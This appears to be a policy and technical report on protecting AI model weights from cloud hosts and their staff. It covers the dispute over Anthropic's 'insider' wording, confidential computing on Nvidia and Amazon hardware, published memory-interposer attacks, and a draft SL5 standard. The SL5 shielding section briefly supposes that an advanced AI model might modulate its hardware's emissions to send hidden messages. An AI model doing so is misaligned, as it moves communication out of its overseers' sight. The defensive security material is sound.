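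An incident in April 2026 shows how people at an outside company can be hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a document by Anthropic, describes contractors at data-labeling companies who exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key. The key let them use several models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They didn't get any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors' legitimate work gave them a way to reach models they had no permission to use. A host's technician is in a similar position but works much closer to the weights.

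### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued that Anthropic had promised more security than it could deliver at its hosts' data centers.

Anthropic made the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 security, which Anthropic applied to its more capable models, was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

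Habryka's argument had four steps:

1. A lab's weights are at most as secure as the hosts that hold them.
2. Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 had to withstand, and the list included "corporate espionage teams". It made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
3. Those companies could mount such an attack. Customers could use Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too, so the weights were probably in many ordinary data centers. An executive who wanted a copy could order staff to alter an entry log or to put a new server for Anthropic somewhere else. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights from a running machine.
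4. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

The third step had the least evidence. Habryka thought it "quite unlikely" that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof entry logs for every machine, but he inferred this from how ordinary data centers work. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic described the necessary hardware protections, which he took as a sign that its hosts didn't yet have them all. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's and might be open to a wider range of attackers, but said he was "really not confident" about this.

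Two exceptions in the policy might have covered the hosts. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Habryka replied that "insiders" plainly meant people who work at Anthropic.

Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to develop new attacks from unknown flaws. Habryka objected that a host's team wouldn't need such an attack. This objection is weak because Anthropic excluded groups based on their capabilities, whichever method they use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft plausibly have both the money and the skill. His better objection is that if those companies qualify, so do many others, which makes it hard to keep the list to about ten.

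Habryka didn't think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and he wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He cared more about whether the policy meant anything. He had long considered its security promises unrealistic, and thought people should know if they couldn't rely on a lab to keep such promises.

### The replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for any partner. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host couldn't extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton replied that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

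Clinton's two answers are compatible, but they reassure in different ways. Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard leaves out the people Habryka was worried about.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point about the May update more directly. He considered Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft unless AI became far more capable.

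Karnofsky thought it natural to group a host's staff with a lab's own. Anyone with authorized access is hard to defend against, and the lab has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in support. He worried mainly that individuals or small groups of terrorists would get hold of models at that level, and a theft by Amazon wouldn't add much to that danger.

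Habryka said he had discussed the policy with 5 to 15 people and that nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that this reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside it, and that he didn't think thousands of people at the company's partners had authorized access to the weights.

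Anthropic's policy had defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. A cloud partner's technicians and managers have that access, even though they don't have permission to see the weights. When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

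If Karnofsky's reading is right, the exclusion covers very few people at a host, and Anthropic has promised to stop attacks by a technician who has a badge but no permission to read the weights. Karnofsky accepted this. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security and that the judgment wasn't his to make. Habryka thought Anthropic probably wasn't protected against them, and neither persuaded the other.

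By the end, they disagreed less about the word "insider" than about whether a host's staff could take the weights. Clinton's reliance on the May update fits poorly with this, because under Karnofsky's meaning of the word, the update doesn't exclude most of the people in Habryka's scenario. Anthropic would need technical barriers that work against those people, such as Nitro at Amazon and equivalents at every other host.

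Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the company's explanation of the May update, which justifies the exclusion by "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". A writer who had hosts' staff in mind would probably have mentioned them. RAND's usage supports Karnofsky only slightly. A commenter searched its report on weight theft and found that its examples of insiders were nearly always employees, though one passage introduced them with "e.g.", which leaves room for others. Habryka put the chance that a neutral judge would prefer his reading at about 75 percent.

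His conclusion that Anthropic was breaking its policy is less certain, because it also depends on a host being able to extract the weights, and he had no direct evidence about Anthropic's arrangements.

### What later versions changed

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the matter. Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 still has no definition of an insider. In different parts of it, Anthropic refers to "employees and other insiders", "employees and contractors", and insiders who are "humans as well as AI systems". The phrase "other insiders" suggests a group wider than the lab's own employees, but the policy doesn't establish whether that group includes a technician at Amazon.

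The rewrite moved the weight security details out of the policy and into regular risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic kept the disputed wording that put corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It still defined those insiders by their access to systems, not to the weights, and didn't list hosts' staff among the attackers out of scope.

The commitment also became looser. Version 2.2 set a standard that Anthropic had to meet. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it can depart from the practices in a risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. This makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, but it doesn't make the weights any safer from a host.

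Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 update as a "minor revision" to a footnote. Before the update, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that it was willing to leave some insiders out because ASL-3 mainly addresses the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It argued that someone who finds a reliable way around the model's safety measures is more likely to cause this than someone who steals the weights. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it doesn't address a rival that wants the model for commercial reasons, even though Anthropic had put corporate espionage in scope.

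In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for AI that can automate the work of top research teams: even malicious insiders with the highest level of access shouldn't be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. It also suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights, even if one is a rival that hosts another's cluster. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

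According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August 2026 risk report kept the same exclusions. Anthropic acknowledged that its weights were becoming harder to protect as it added computing from providers whose security varied in maturity. It also wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that ASL-3 precautions were no longer enough, because Anthropic now had an internal model whose theft would be "extremely bad".

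### Colossus, where the host develops Grok

The definitions matter most when the host is also a competitor. Google, which develops Gemini, and Microsoft, which now trains its own frontier models, both offer Claude through their clouds. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI business, xAI, develops Grok. Microsoft has a license to use OpenAI's models for its own purposes, but SpaceX has no known license to do the same with Claude's weights.

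Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and apparently shares Colossus 2 with xAI, under agreements that either company can end at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Suppose SpaceX decided to copy Claude's weights to improve Grok. The table applies the different readings of Anthropic's 2025 wording to the people who might take part.

| Person at SpaceX | Insiders work for Anthropic (Habryka) | Insiders include hosts' staff with access to the systems | Insiders have authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky) |
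|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who repairs Anthropic's servers | Anthropic has promised protection | Excluded | Anthropic has promised protection |
| Administrator of the management plane | Anthropic has promised protection | Excluded | Anthropic has promised protection, unless the administrator also has permission to access the weights |
| Grok researcher with no access to Anthropic's machines | Anthropic has promised protection | Anthropic has promised protection | Anthropic has promised protection |

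The middle reading is strange because Anthropic would have promised to stop a Grok researcher acting alone, but not the technician who could help. An espionage team would recruit that technician first, so the promise would cover the people least able to steal the weights. Habryka's reading avoids this problem, but it requires Anthropic to be highly protected against a company that owns the building and the machines.

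Unusual access by xAI's staff should be easier to notice at Colossus 1 than at Colossus 2. A Grok engineer has no obvious reason to be near the servers at Colossus 1, so a visit should attract attention. At Colossus 2, xAI's staff work on their own machines every day. If the same administrators look after both labs' equipment, Anthropic can't treat their presence as a warning sign and has to depend on separate accounts, networks and halls.

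The published security measures are for Anthropic as a whole. The February report, written before the SpaceX deal, lists ten controls, and the August report lists the same ten. Many of them control how Anthropic's own people reach the weights:

- A second Anthropic employee has to approve requests for access to the weights.
- Employees' devices run only approved software, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
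- People log in with hardware security keys, and those with high-level cloud access have to do so again every hour.

A SpaceX technician who tried to read a server's memory wouldn't have to ask Anthropic for access or log in from an Anthropic laptop, so these controls wouldn't hinder the attempt. Limits on outgoing data could slow down sending the weights over the network if SpaceX's staff can't change the limits, but they wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Centralized monitoring might detect unusual server behavior. Anthropic lists physical attacks and compromised cloud infrastructure among the six kinds of attack it considers, so it may have other defenses it keeps private. It also withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report.

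Anthropic's policy makes an Anthropic officer responsible for checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. An agreement to put Claude's weights on a competitor's machines should count as a major contract. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result of the check, and it allows the company to withhold information that a contract requires it to keep confidential.

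### Motive and the cost of being caught

Habryka guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If each company were equally likely and decided independently, the second guess would be about 2 percent per company. He made both guesses before SpaceX became a host, and neither is an estimate of the chance that an attempt would succeed.

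He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a huge fraud that a major company committed anyway. But a host might find its theft harder to hide, because it would be stealing from a customer whose engineers watch the machines constantly, while Volkswagen was deceiving regulators about its own cars.

In a discussion on Twitter, Habryka imagined a world in which the bet could look attractive to Microsoft. Having the best model would be worth 30 percent of its share price, stealing Claude's weights would make this 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught would be below 10 percent. The expected gain would then be

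0.30 × 0.10 = 3 percent of the company's value

With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the theft would pay only if being caught cost Microsoft less than about 30 percent of its value. If being caught cost half the company's value, the chance of it would have to be below 6 percent. Habryka agreed that the bet didn't look good at the time but thought it could within months.

The calculation leaves out the risk to the executives who would make the decision. Copying a customer's model would probably be a serious crime, and they could go to prison even if shareholders profited. They would also need help from technicians, administrators and the researchers who would use the stolen model, any of whom could report the theft. A host that wants to learn from a rival could instead train on the model's answers, which is less dangerous. However, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weight theft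 to become more attractive as the company closes off such alternatives.

SpaceX has an obvious motive for theft because its Grok model competes directly with Claude. It also has a lot to lose, because it rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic, and stealing from one would give the other a strong reason to leave. The notice terms somewhat weaken this deterrent, since a host has less to lose from a customer that may leave soon anyway. Amazon has less reason to steal because it has invested heavily in Anthropic. A theft ordered by any of these companies' leaders seems unlikely, although the estimates are only guesses and the value of the best model may keep rising.

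These deterrents are much weaker against individuals. A technician who takes a bribe doesn't bear the host's commercial losses, and a spy agency that recruits one may not care what happens to either company. The technician can act without an executive's permission, although the theft would then be harder to hide from colleagues.

A lab can make both kinds of theft riskier by controlling some of the evidence, for example with its own cameras and entry logs that the host can't edit. In Habryka's example, raising the chance of being caught from 10 to 50 percent would make the theft a bad bet even if being caught cost Microsoft only 6 percent of its value.

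## Protecting weights from someone who can touch the hardware

Cameras and entry logs make theft riskier for a host's staff, but they don't limit what someone can do after reaching a server. That depends on the person's access to the machine and how well the hardware resists physical attacks.

### Administering, standing beside and opening a machine

A host's staff may be able to administer a machine remotely, stand beside it, or open it and replace its parts. Different people often have different kinds of access. An administrator may never see the cluster, and a guard may walk past the servers every day without having a login. A repair technician may have all three kinds of access.

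| Power | What it allows without protection | Main protections | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administer the machine | Reading memory, or changing the software that starts | No operator access, confidential computing, attestation | Switching the machine off, or exploiting an undiscovered flaw |
| Stand beside it | Unplugging cables, using exposed ports, picking up stray radio signals | Encrypted links, disabled ports, locked racks, shielded rooms | An outage |
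| Open it or replace its parts | Attaching a device to memory or internal wiring, or swapping in an altered part | Memory encryption, tamper detection, supervision, inspection | A skilled attack on a running machine, or a hidden device |

Confidential computing is most useful against administrators. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that in confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs close every path from a server's BMC to the customer's data and report only their basic health. They also turn off a debugging connection and the performance counters, which could reveal what the chip is calculating.

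The host still controls parts of the newest bare-metal systems. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform separates control of the network from the server's operating system, so a tenant can't see or change how the host has set up the network. This protects the host from a hostile tenant, but it also means a lab that doesn't trust the host has to encrypt its traffic.

### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

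*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), is the most detailed public plan for using confidential computing to protect weights from a host. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the hardware's protected area, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage.

The lab encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A host program starts the lab's approved software in the protected area and passes it the encrypted weights. To get the decryption key, the software sends the key system an attestation report that includes a temporary public key. The key system encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so the host can carry the messages without being able to read the decryption key. The software then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

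The weights also have to reach the accelerator safely. In the simplest version, the accelerator contacts the key system directly and decrypts the weights internally, so the server's main processor handles only encrypted data. In another, a protected area on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The lab then has to trust two protected areas, often from two manufacturers.

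If an accelerator has no confidential computing features, the host can attach it to the main processor's protected area and block all other access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is "not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

They compare three places to run the key system.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's key service | Easy to set up, and often has built-in support for attestation | Someone who compromises the host, or the lab's administrator account there, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
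| A machine the lab controls | The host can't change the rules | The lab has to build the system well and secure its connection to the cluster |
| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves the hardware | It is hard to build, and some systems have no safe place to keep the key through a restart |

A lab that wants protection from its host should avoid the host's key service. The strongest choice is to run the key system inside the protected area. The paper concludes that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Wherever the system runs, the lab should log each use. For the riskiest models, the lab could also keep the key system offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

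Even with its own key system, the lab has to trust several other things:

- The chip maker has to protect the keys that sign attestation reports, because anyone who steals them can forge a report.
- The approved software must not leak the weights. The paper recommends letting both companies read its source code.
- The finished program must match that source code. The lab and the host can each build the program separately and check that the results are identical.
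- The lab has to cancel its approval of old versions. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw and receive the key as usual.

The plan covers only running finished models. It leaves out training, the links between accelerators, and backups, and an attacker could bypass the whole system by taking the weights from an unprotected backup.

### Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators compared

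Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that confidential computing separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the customer that controls the data. This separation works best when the host doesn't make the chip. At Abilene, Oracle runs GPUs that Nvidia designed, so an attacker inside Oracle would still have to defeat Nvidia's protections. A lab that rents Trainium chips from Amazon or TPUs from Google depends on one company to both run the chips and secure them.

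The table compares three generations of Nvidia hardware with the Amazon chip used at Project Rainier.

| Accelerator | Memory isolation | Links between chips | Attestation | Physical attacks the maker aims to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Yes, with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor | Unencrypted when eight GPUs work together | Yes | Basic attacks only |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, first for up to eight GPUs and since October 2026 for 72-GPU racks | Encrypted in the eight-GPU version | Yes | Basic attacks only |
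| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, across 72 GPUs and 36 main processors | Encrypted throughout the rack | Yes | Not stated on Nvidia's product page |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Nitro gives staff no command for reading data; encryption of the chip's own memory is not documented | Amazon promises protection but doesn't explain the method | Yes, for the server's software | Amazon relies mainly on building security |

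Vera Rubin is the biggest improvement for large models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as a single protected area, whereas a lab that split a model across eight Hopper GPUs had to send partial results over unencrypted links. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, and suggests that customers can now check a cloud provider's security cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. That check is reliable only as long as nobody can forge the attestation.

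Dedicated clusters have also been a poor fit for Nvidia's earlier confidential computing, which was built around virtual machines, while labs often want bare metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched a version for dedicated bare-metal servers, Confidential Bare Metal, on October 21, 2026. The lab manages its own software, and the design treats the host as untrusted. On the same day, Nvidia extended support to 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks, the type that Oracle first installed at Abilene. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra there, so probably without this protection.

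Google offers Confidential Bare Metal on its machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its Confidential VMs and Confidential Space services can protect work on a server's main processor, but that doesn't necessarily mean they protect weights on an attached TPU. A lab that uses TPUs should ask Google for each protection in the table and ask whether the lab's own staff can verify it.

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure and SpaceX's AI business among the providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Oracle isn't on the list, which may be incomplete. A provider's support for the feature doesn't prove that a lab has turned it on. SpaceX has an interest both as a host and as a model owner, because it rents machines to Anthropic and uses Nvidia's technology to protect its own models on other companies' premises.

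Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct it from incomplete public information, and only one component had open source code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls the technology "a major step forward" but finds that it doesn't always protect metadata. For example, it encrypts the content of some messages between the main processor and the GPU but not the details of how they are queued. This is much less serious than leaking the weights, but it could help an attacker study the system.

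### Why training is harder to protect

A server that runs a finished model does the same job all day and can keep the same approved software for months, while a training run involves thousands of machines, changing software and repeated copying of the weights.

The lab first has to attest far more hardware. A run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 Vera Rubin racks, which contain roughly 150,000 GPUs and CPUs in total, plus network switches. Checking each chip separately isn't enough, because an attacker might substitute a component or pass along a genuine report from another machine. Nertney and Gilson (2026), engineers at Nvidia, report that they have had problems tying components together securely, that manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, and that standards for judging the reports have gaps. The lab also has to repeat these checks throughout the run because repairs are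 frequent.

The protected area of a Vera Rubin rack also ends at the rack, but training data constantly moves between racks. The lab needs a second layer of encryption for that traffic, fast enough not to slow the accelerators. Nvidia offers network hardware that can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, and Nertney and Gilson describe a confidential computing system that spans several machines. Each additional layer has its own keys and software to secure.

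Confidential computing also makes training code harder to debug and change. Researchers often use debugging tools to find out why a run has slowed down, but Nvidia's full confidential mode turns off the performance counters they need. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on and keeps the encryption, but gives up some protection against anyone who can read them. Researchers also change training code often, and the lab has to approve each new version before the machines receive their keys, so if approval takes a day, researchers will want a way around it.

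Software that runs a finished model can block everything except answers from leaving the protected area. A rule this simple is harder to enforce during training, because training software also has to save checkpoints, which contain the weights. The lab can require the software to encrypt every checkpoint before saving it, but must then make sure that no approved program can save an unencrypted copy. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that current accelerators can't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data.

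Even a small loss of speed matters at this scale. Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its supporting tests measured running finished models, not training them. If training lost 2 percent of its speed, a cluster of 500,000 accelerators would lose the equivalent of 10,000. The actual loss could be higher, since "up to" describes the best case.

For now, a lab will find it easier to protect the servers that run a finished model than the servers that train one. But protecting only the first group leaves a gap at training sites, where the newest and most valuable weights first appear.

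### Physical attacks that researchers have published

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeated processor protections with a device placed between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5 and affects TDX and SEV-SNP, the confidential computing features of recent Intel and AMD server processors. It also breaks attestation for Nvidia GPUs that rely on those processors.

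The researchers recovered secret signing keys from a machine with AMD's newest relevant defense turned on, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The underlying weakness is deterministic memory encryption, in which identical data can produce identical encrypted values. Nvidia avoids this on the connection between the main processor and the GPU by changing the encryption with every message. The researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. They had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

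Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to stop attacks that require physical access, and AMD added that it had no plans to provide a fix. This position is defensible for a chip maker, because most customers trust the people in the building more than strangers on the network. But a lab worried about its host's technicians needs protection against physical attacks.

The replies also show that suppliers' threat models differ. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against such devices on memory connections among Nvidia's goals, and excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". But Nvidia relied on Intel and AMD to protect the main processor's memory, and neither company promised to stop someone with physical access. A lab therefore has to check the threat model of every supplier in the chain. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues say commercial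 threat models exclude physical attacks altogether.

Vera Rubin NVL72 uses Nvidia's own CPUs, so TEE.fail's results for Intel and AMD don't directly apply to it, though it might still be vulnerable to a similar attack. Nvidia also sells an eight-GPU Rubin system with x86 CPUs, the type that Intel and AMD make. Two clusters with Rubin GPUs may therefore differ in their exposure to such attacks.

These attacks targeted ordinary memory, not the high-bandwidth memory packaged with the accelerator. Tapping one accelerator would also expose only a small part of a large model. If a lab divides the weights evenly among 72 GPUs, each holds about 1.4 percent. Stealing a key is more dangerous because one key may unlock all the weights.

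A forged attestation could have the same result, and the attacker might not have to enter the cluster. An attacker who took a signing key from a genuine processor elsewhere could use it to pass off their own machine as a protected one and request the key that decrypts the weights. A lab with a dedicated cluster can defend against this by recording the identity of every chip at delivery and rejecting attestations from any other chip. This is much harder in a public cloud, where the lab's work may move among machines it has never seen.

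### Guards, cameras, tamper detection and two-person rules

Some chip makers leave protection against physical attacks to their customers, so the building has to provide it. An attacker generally needs a tool and some uninterrupted time with a suitable machine. Physical security can deny the attacker that time or make sure that someone notices the attempt.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It calls for motion sensors inside and entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. The government rules require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. A running cluster resembles the first case because its accelerators always hold decrypted weights. On a campus the size of Rainier's in Indiana, meeting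 the 5-minute limit would probably require guards near each building.

Door alarms don't help against a technician who is allowed to be there, so the draft requires two authorized people to be present at all times and an escort for everyone without the highest clearance. But if both people work for the host, a manager can order them to take part in a theft. Pairing a host technician with a lab employee is safer, because a thief then has to recruit someone at each company or deceive one of them.

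This arrangement needs a lot of staff. Covering one post day and night takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. A large site has many repairs under way at once, so the lab would need several posts or have to limit where repairs take place.

A lab can reduce the need for supervision by ensuring that nobody opens a machine while it holds weights. Staff could shut down a faulty server, which clears its GPU memory and temporary keys, and move it to a separate repair room, where a technician could steal only encrypted disks. A switch that cuts the power when someone opens the case would help enforce the rule, but false alarms would interrupt training, and a saboteur could set off the switches.

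Even with a repair room, a technician could hide a device in an empty server and wait for the lab to load weights onto it again. Attestation may not reveal a device that leaves the software unchanged. The draft recommends X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and at intervals afterward. At a site as large as Abilene, staff could probably examine only a sample of machines. They could choose these at random and add any that a technician opened without a recorded reason.

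Cameras help investigators match each repair to a person and a time, unless someone works out of view behind a rack. But cameras are also networked computers that film sensitive equipment. The draft bans cameras and microphones used for video calls from its most secure areas, so a lab would have to decide where security cameras may go and keep their network separate from the servers.

All of these measures are weaker if the host's executives order the theft, since they may control the guards, the doors and the cameras. The lab can still withhold keys from any server that is moved unexpectedly or restarts without explanation, but this works only before the server receives the key. Once the weights are in memory, the lab depends on the hardware's resistance to tampering and on having its own staff in the building.

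## What Security Level 5 would require of a cluster

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the protection a lab would need against an attacker who can combine bribery, break-ins and secret software flaws in one operation. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard adopts RAND's highest attacker category, which covers about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's help. Such an attacker could target a lab, its host and its chip supplier at the same time, and could keep trying after many failures.

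The draft's main use case is a lab that has nearly automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. This assumption shapes the design, because a lab can cut a model off from the outside world much more easily if the public doesn't use it. They also expect states to have strong reasons to steal those models or to stop a rival from having them.

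### The draft and its authors

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group led by Thiergart and Philip Reiner within the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. The group wants US labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within about six months of deciding to. It thinks that on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

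Six people wrote the draft, with advice from labs, government specialists and data center companies. They thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, and Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who answered Habryka in the dispute over insiders. Being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. Nobody on the list then worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle, though the list was unfinished. The draft may therefore reflect the labs' needs better than the problems of the hosts that would have to implement much of it.

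The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as 43 additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls, and they plan to add requirements from the US military's rules for classified cloud computing. A measure may be missing from the draft because a lab can put it in place quickly.

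The online edition, dated June 4, is still version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About*). Its text on the architecture, the limit on outgoing data and the open questions matches the March draft. NIST (2026) put a talk by Thiergart on the agenda of a workshop about AI data center security, along with one on a RAND standard for SL3. The draft uses NIST's catalog, but neither that nor the workshop makes it an official standard.

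### An isolated network with Weight Enclaves inside it

The draft's SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. The lab uses it to develop, train and internally run the models it has decided to protect at this level, which the draft calls covered models. The network can span several data centers and the lab's offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

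The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, which are those that train a model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. A researcher elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send an enclave a question or submit a program to it, but can't open the weights. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. If data is too large for an enclave's outgoing limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted disks.

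An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so an engineer can't log in to a machine that holds weights and try commands to find out why a training run has slowed. This would be a big change for researchers, who often work by making small edits and seeing what happens.

The rules are looser outside the enclaves. An automated research project might work like this:

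1. A covered model inside an enclave designs an experiment.
2. The plan, which is only a few pages of text, crosses the boundary.
3. A less capable model outside the enclave writes the code and runs it on a confined machine, without full human review.
4. The results go back into the enclave, where incoming data doesn't use up the outgoing limit.

A host normally manages many sites from a few control centers, but it couldn't reach machines on the SL5 Network that way because the network is isolated. It would have to build a separate management plane for the cluster and put the people who use it inside the protected area. This would remove the danger of sharing one management plane between a lab and the public cloud.

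### Shielded rooms and racks

All equipment on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, an area built to an adapted version of the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. The same rules apply to offices, so a researcher in San Francisco would need a Red Zone there to use the network.

Much of the construction is meant to stop stray signals. Computers give off radio waves, and the current they draw varies slightly as they work. A spy with sensitive equipment can sometimes use these signals to work out what a machine is processing. The draft therefore calls for radio shielding around each Red Zone and equipment that smooths the power supply. It also bans all wireless devices.

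Racks inside a Weight Enclave also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. An unusual additional reason for the shielding, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machines' emissions to send a hidden message. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of these racks, each with openings for power, data and usually liquid cooling. The draft leaves open whether a weaker shield would be enough.

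Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone have to run through hardened pipes with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. The government's rules for rooms used for classified work require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Most of this would be expensive for a host to add to a finished building. Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs can't retrofit such facilities on short notice, so a lab that might want SL5 in 2029 has to settle the layout with its builder well before then.

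### Accelerators that can refuse their own server

On an ordinary server, the main processor controls the accelerators and can read their memory. Under the draft, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, and even a server administrator with full privileges cannot override it. After the accelerator passes attestation and receives the encrypted weights, it blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the weights. Before restoring that access, it encrypts anything the server could read.

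The accelerators also have to identify one another before exchanging data, encrypt every link between them and reject unsigned code. Each chip should detect tampering and perhaps erase its contents in response. Current chips do not meet all of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the main processor for part of its isolation.

Chip makers need to know these requirements before they finish a design, which can be years before a data center receives the chips. Getting the requirements to them is harder when the host buys the chips, as Oracle does at Abilene, because the lab then has to persuade the host to put them in the purchase contract or deal with the chip maker directly. The draft also calls for the lab to test a sample before accepting delivery, for instance by checking that a server can't read the accelerator's memory.

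### Vetted staff and subcontractors

The draft gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

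Employees' obligations also grow with each level. At SenL-3, they have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 also requires them to give notice of travel, and SenL-5 restricts where they can work after leaving.

People need SenL-5 clearance to count toward the draft's two-person rule or to escort others in a Red Zone. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must also approve important operations on the weights. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret key so that neither person's part works alone.

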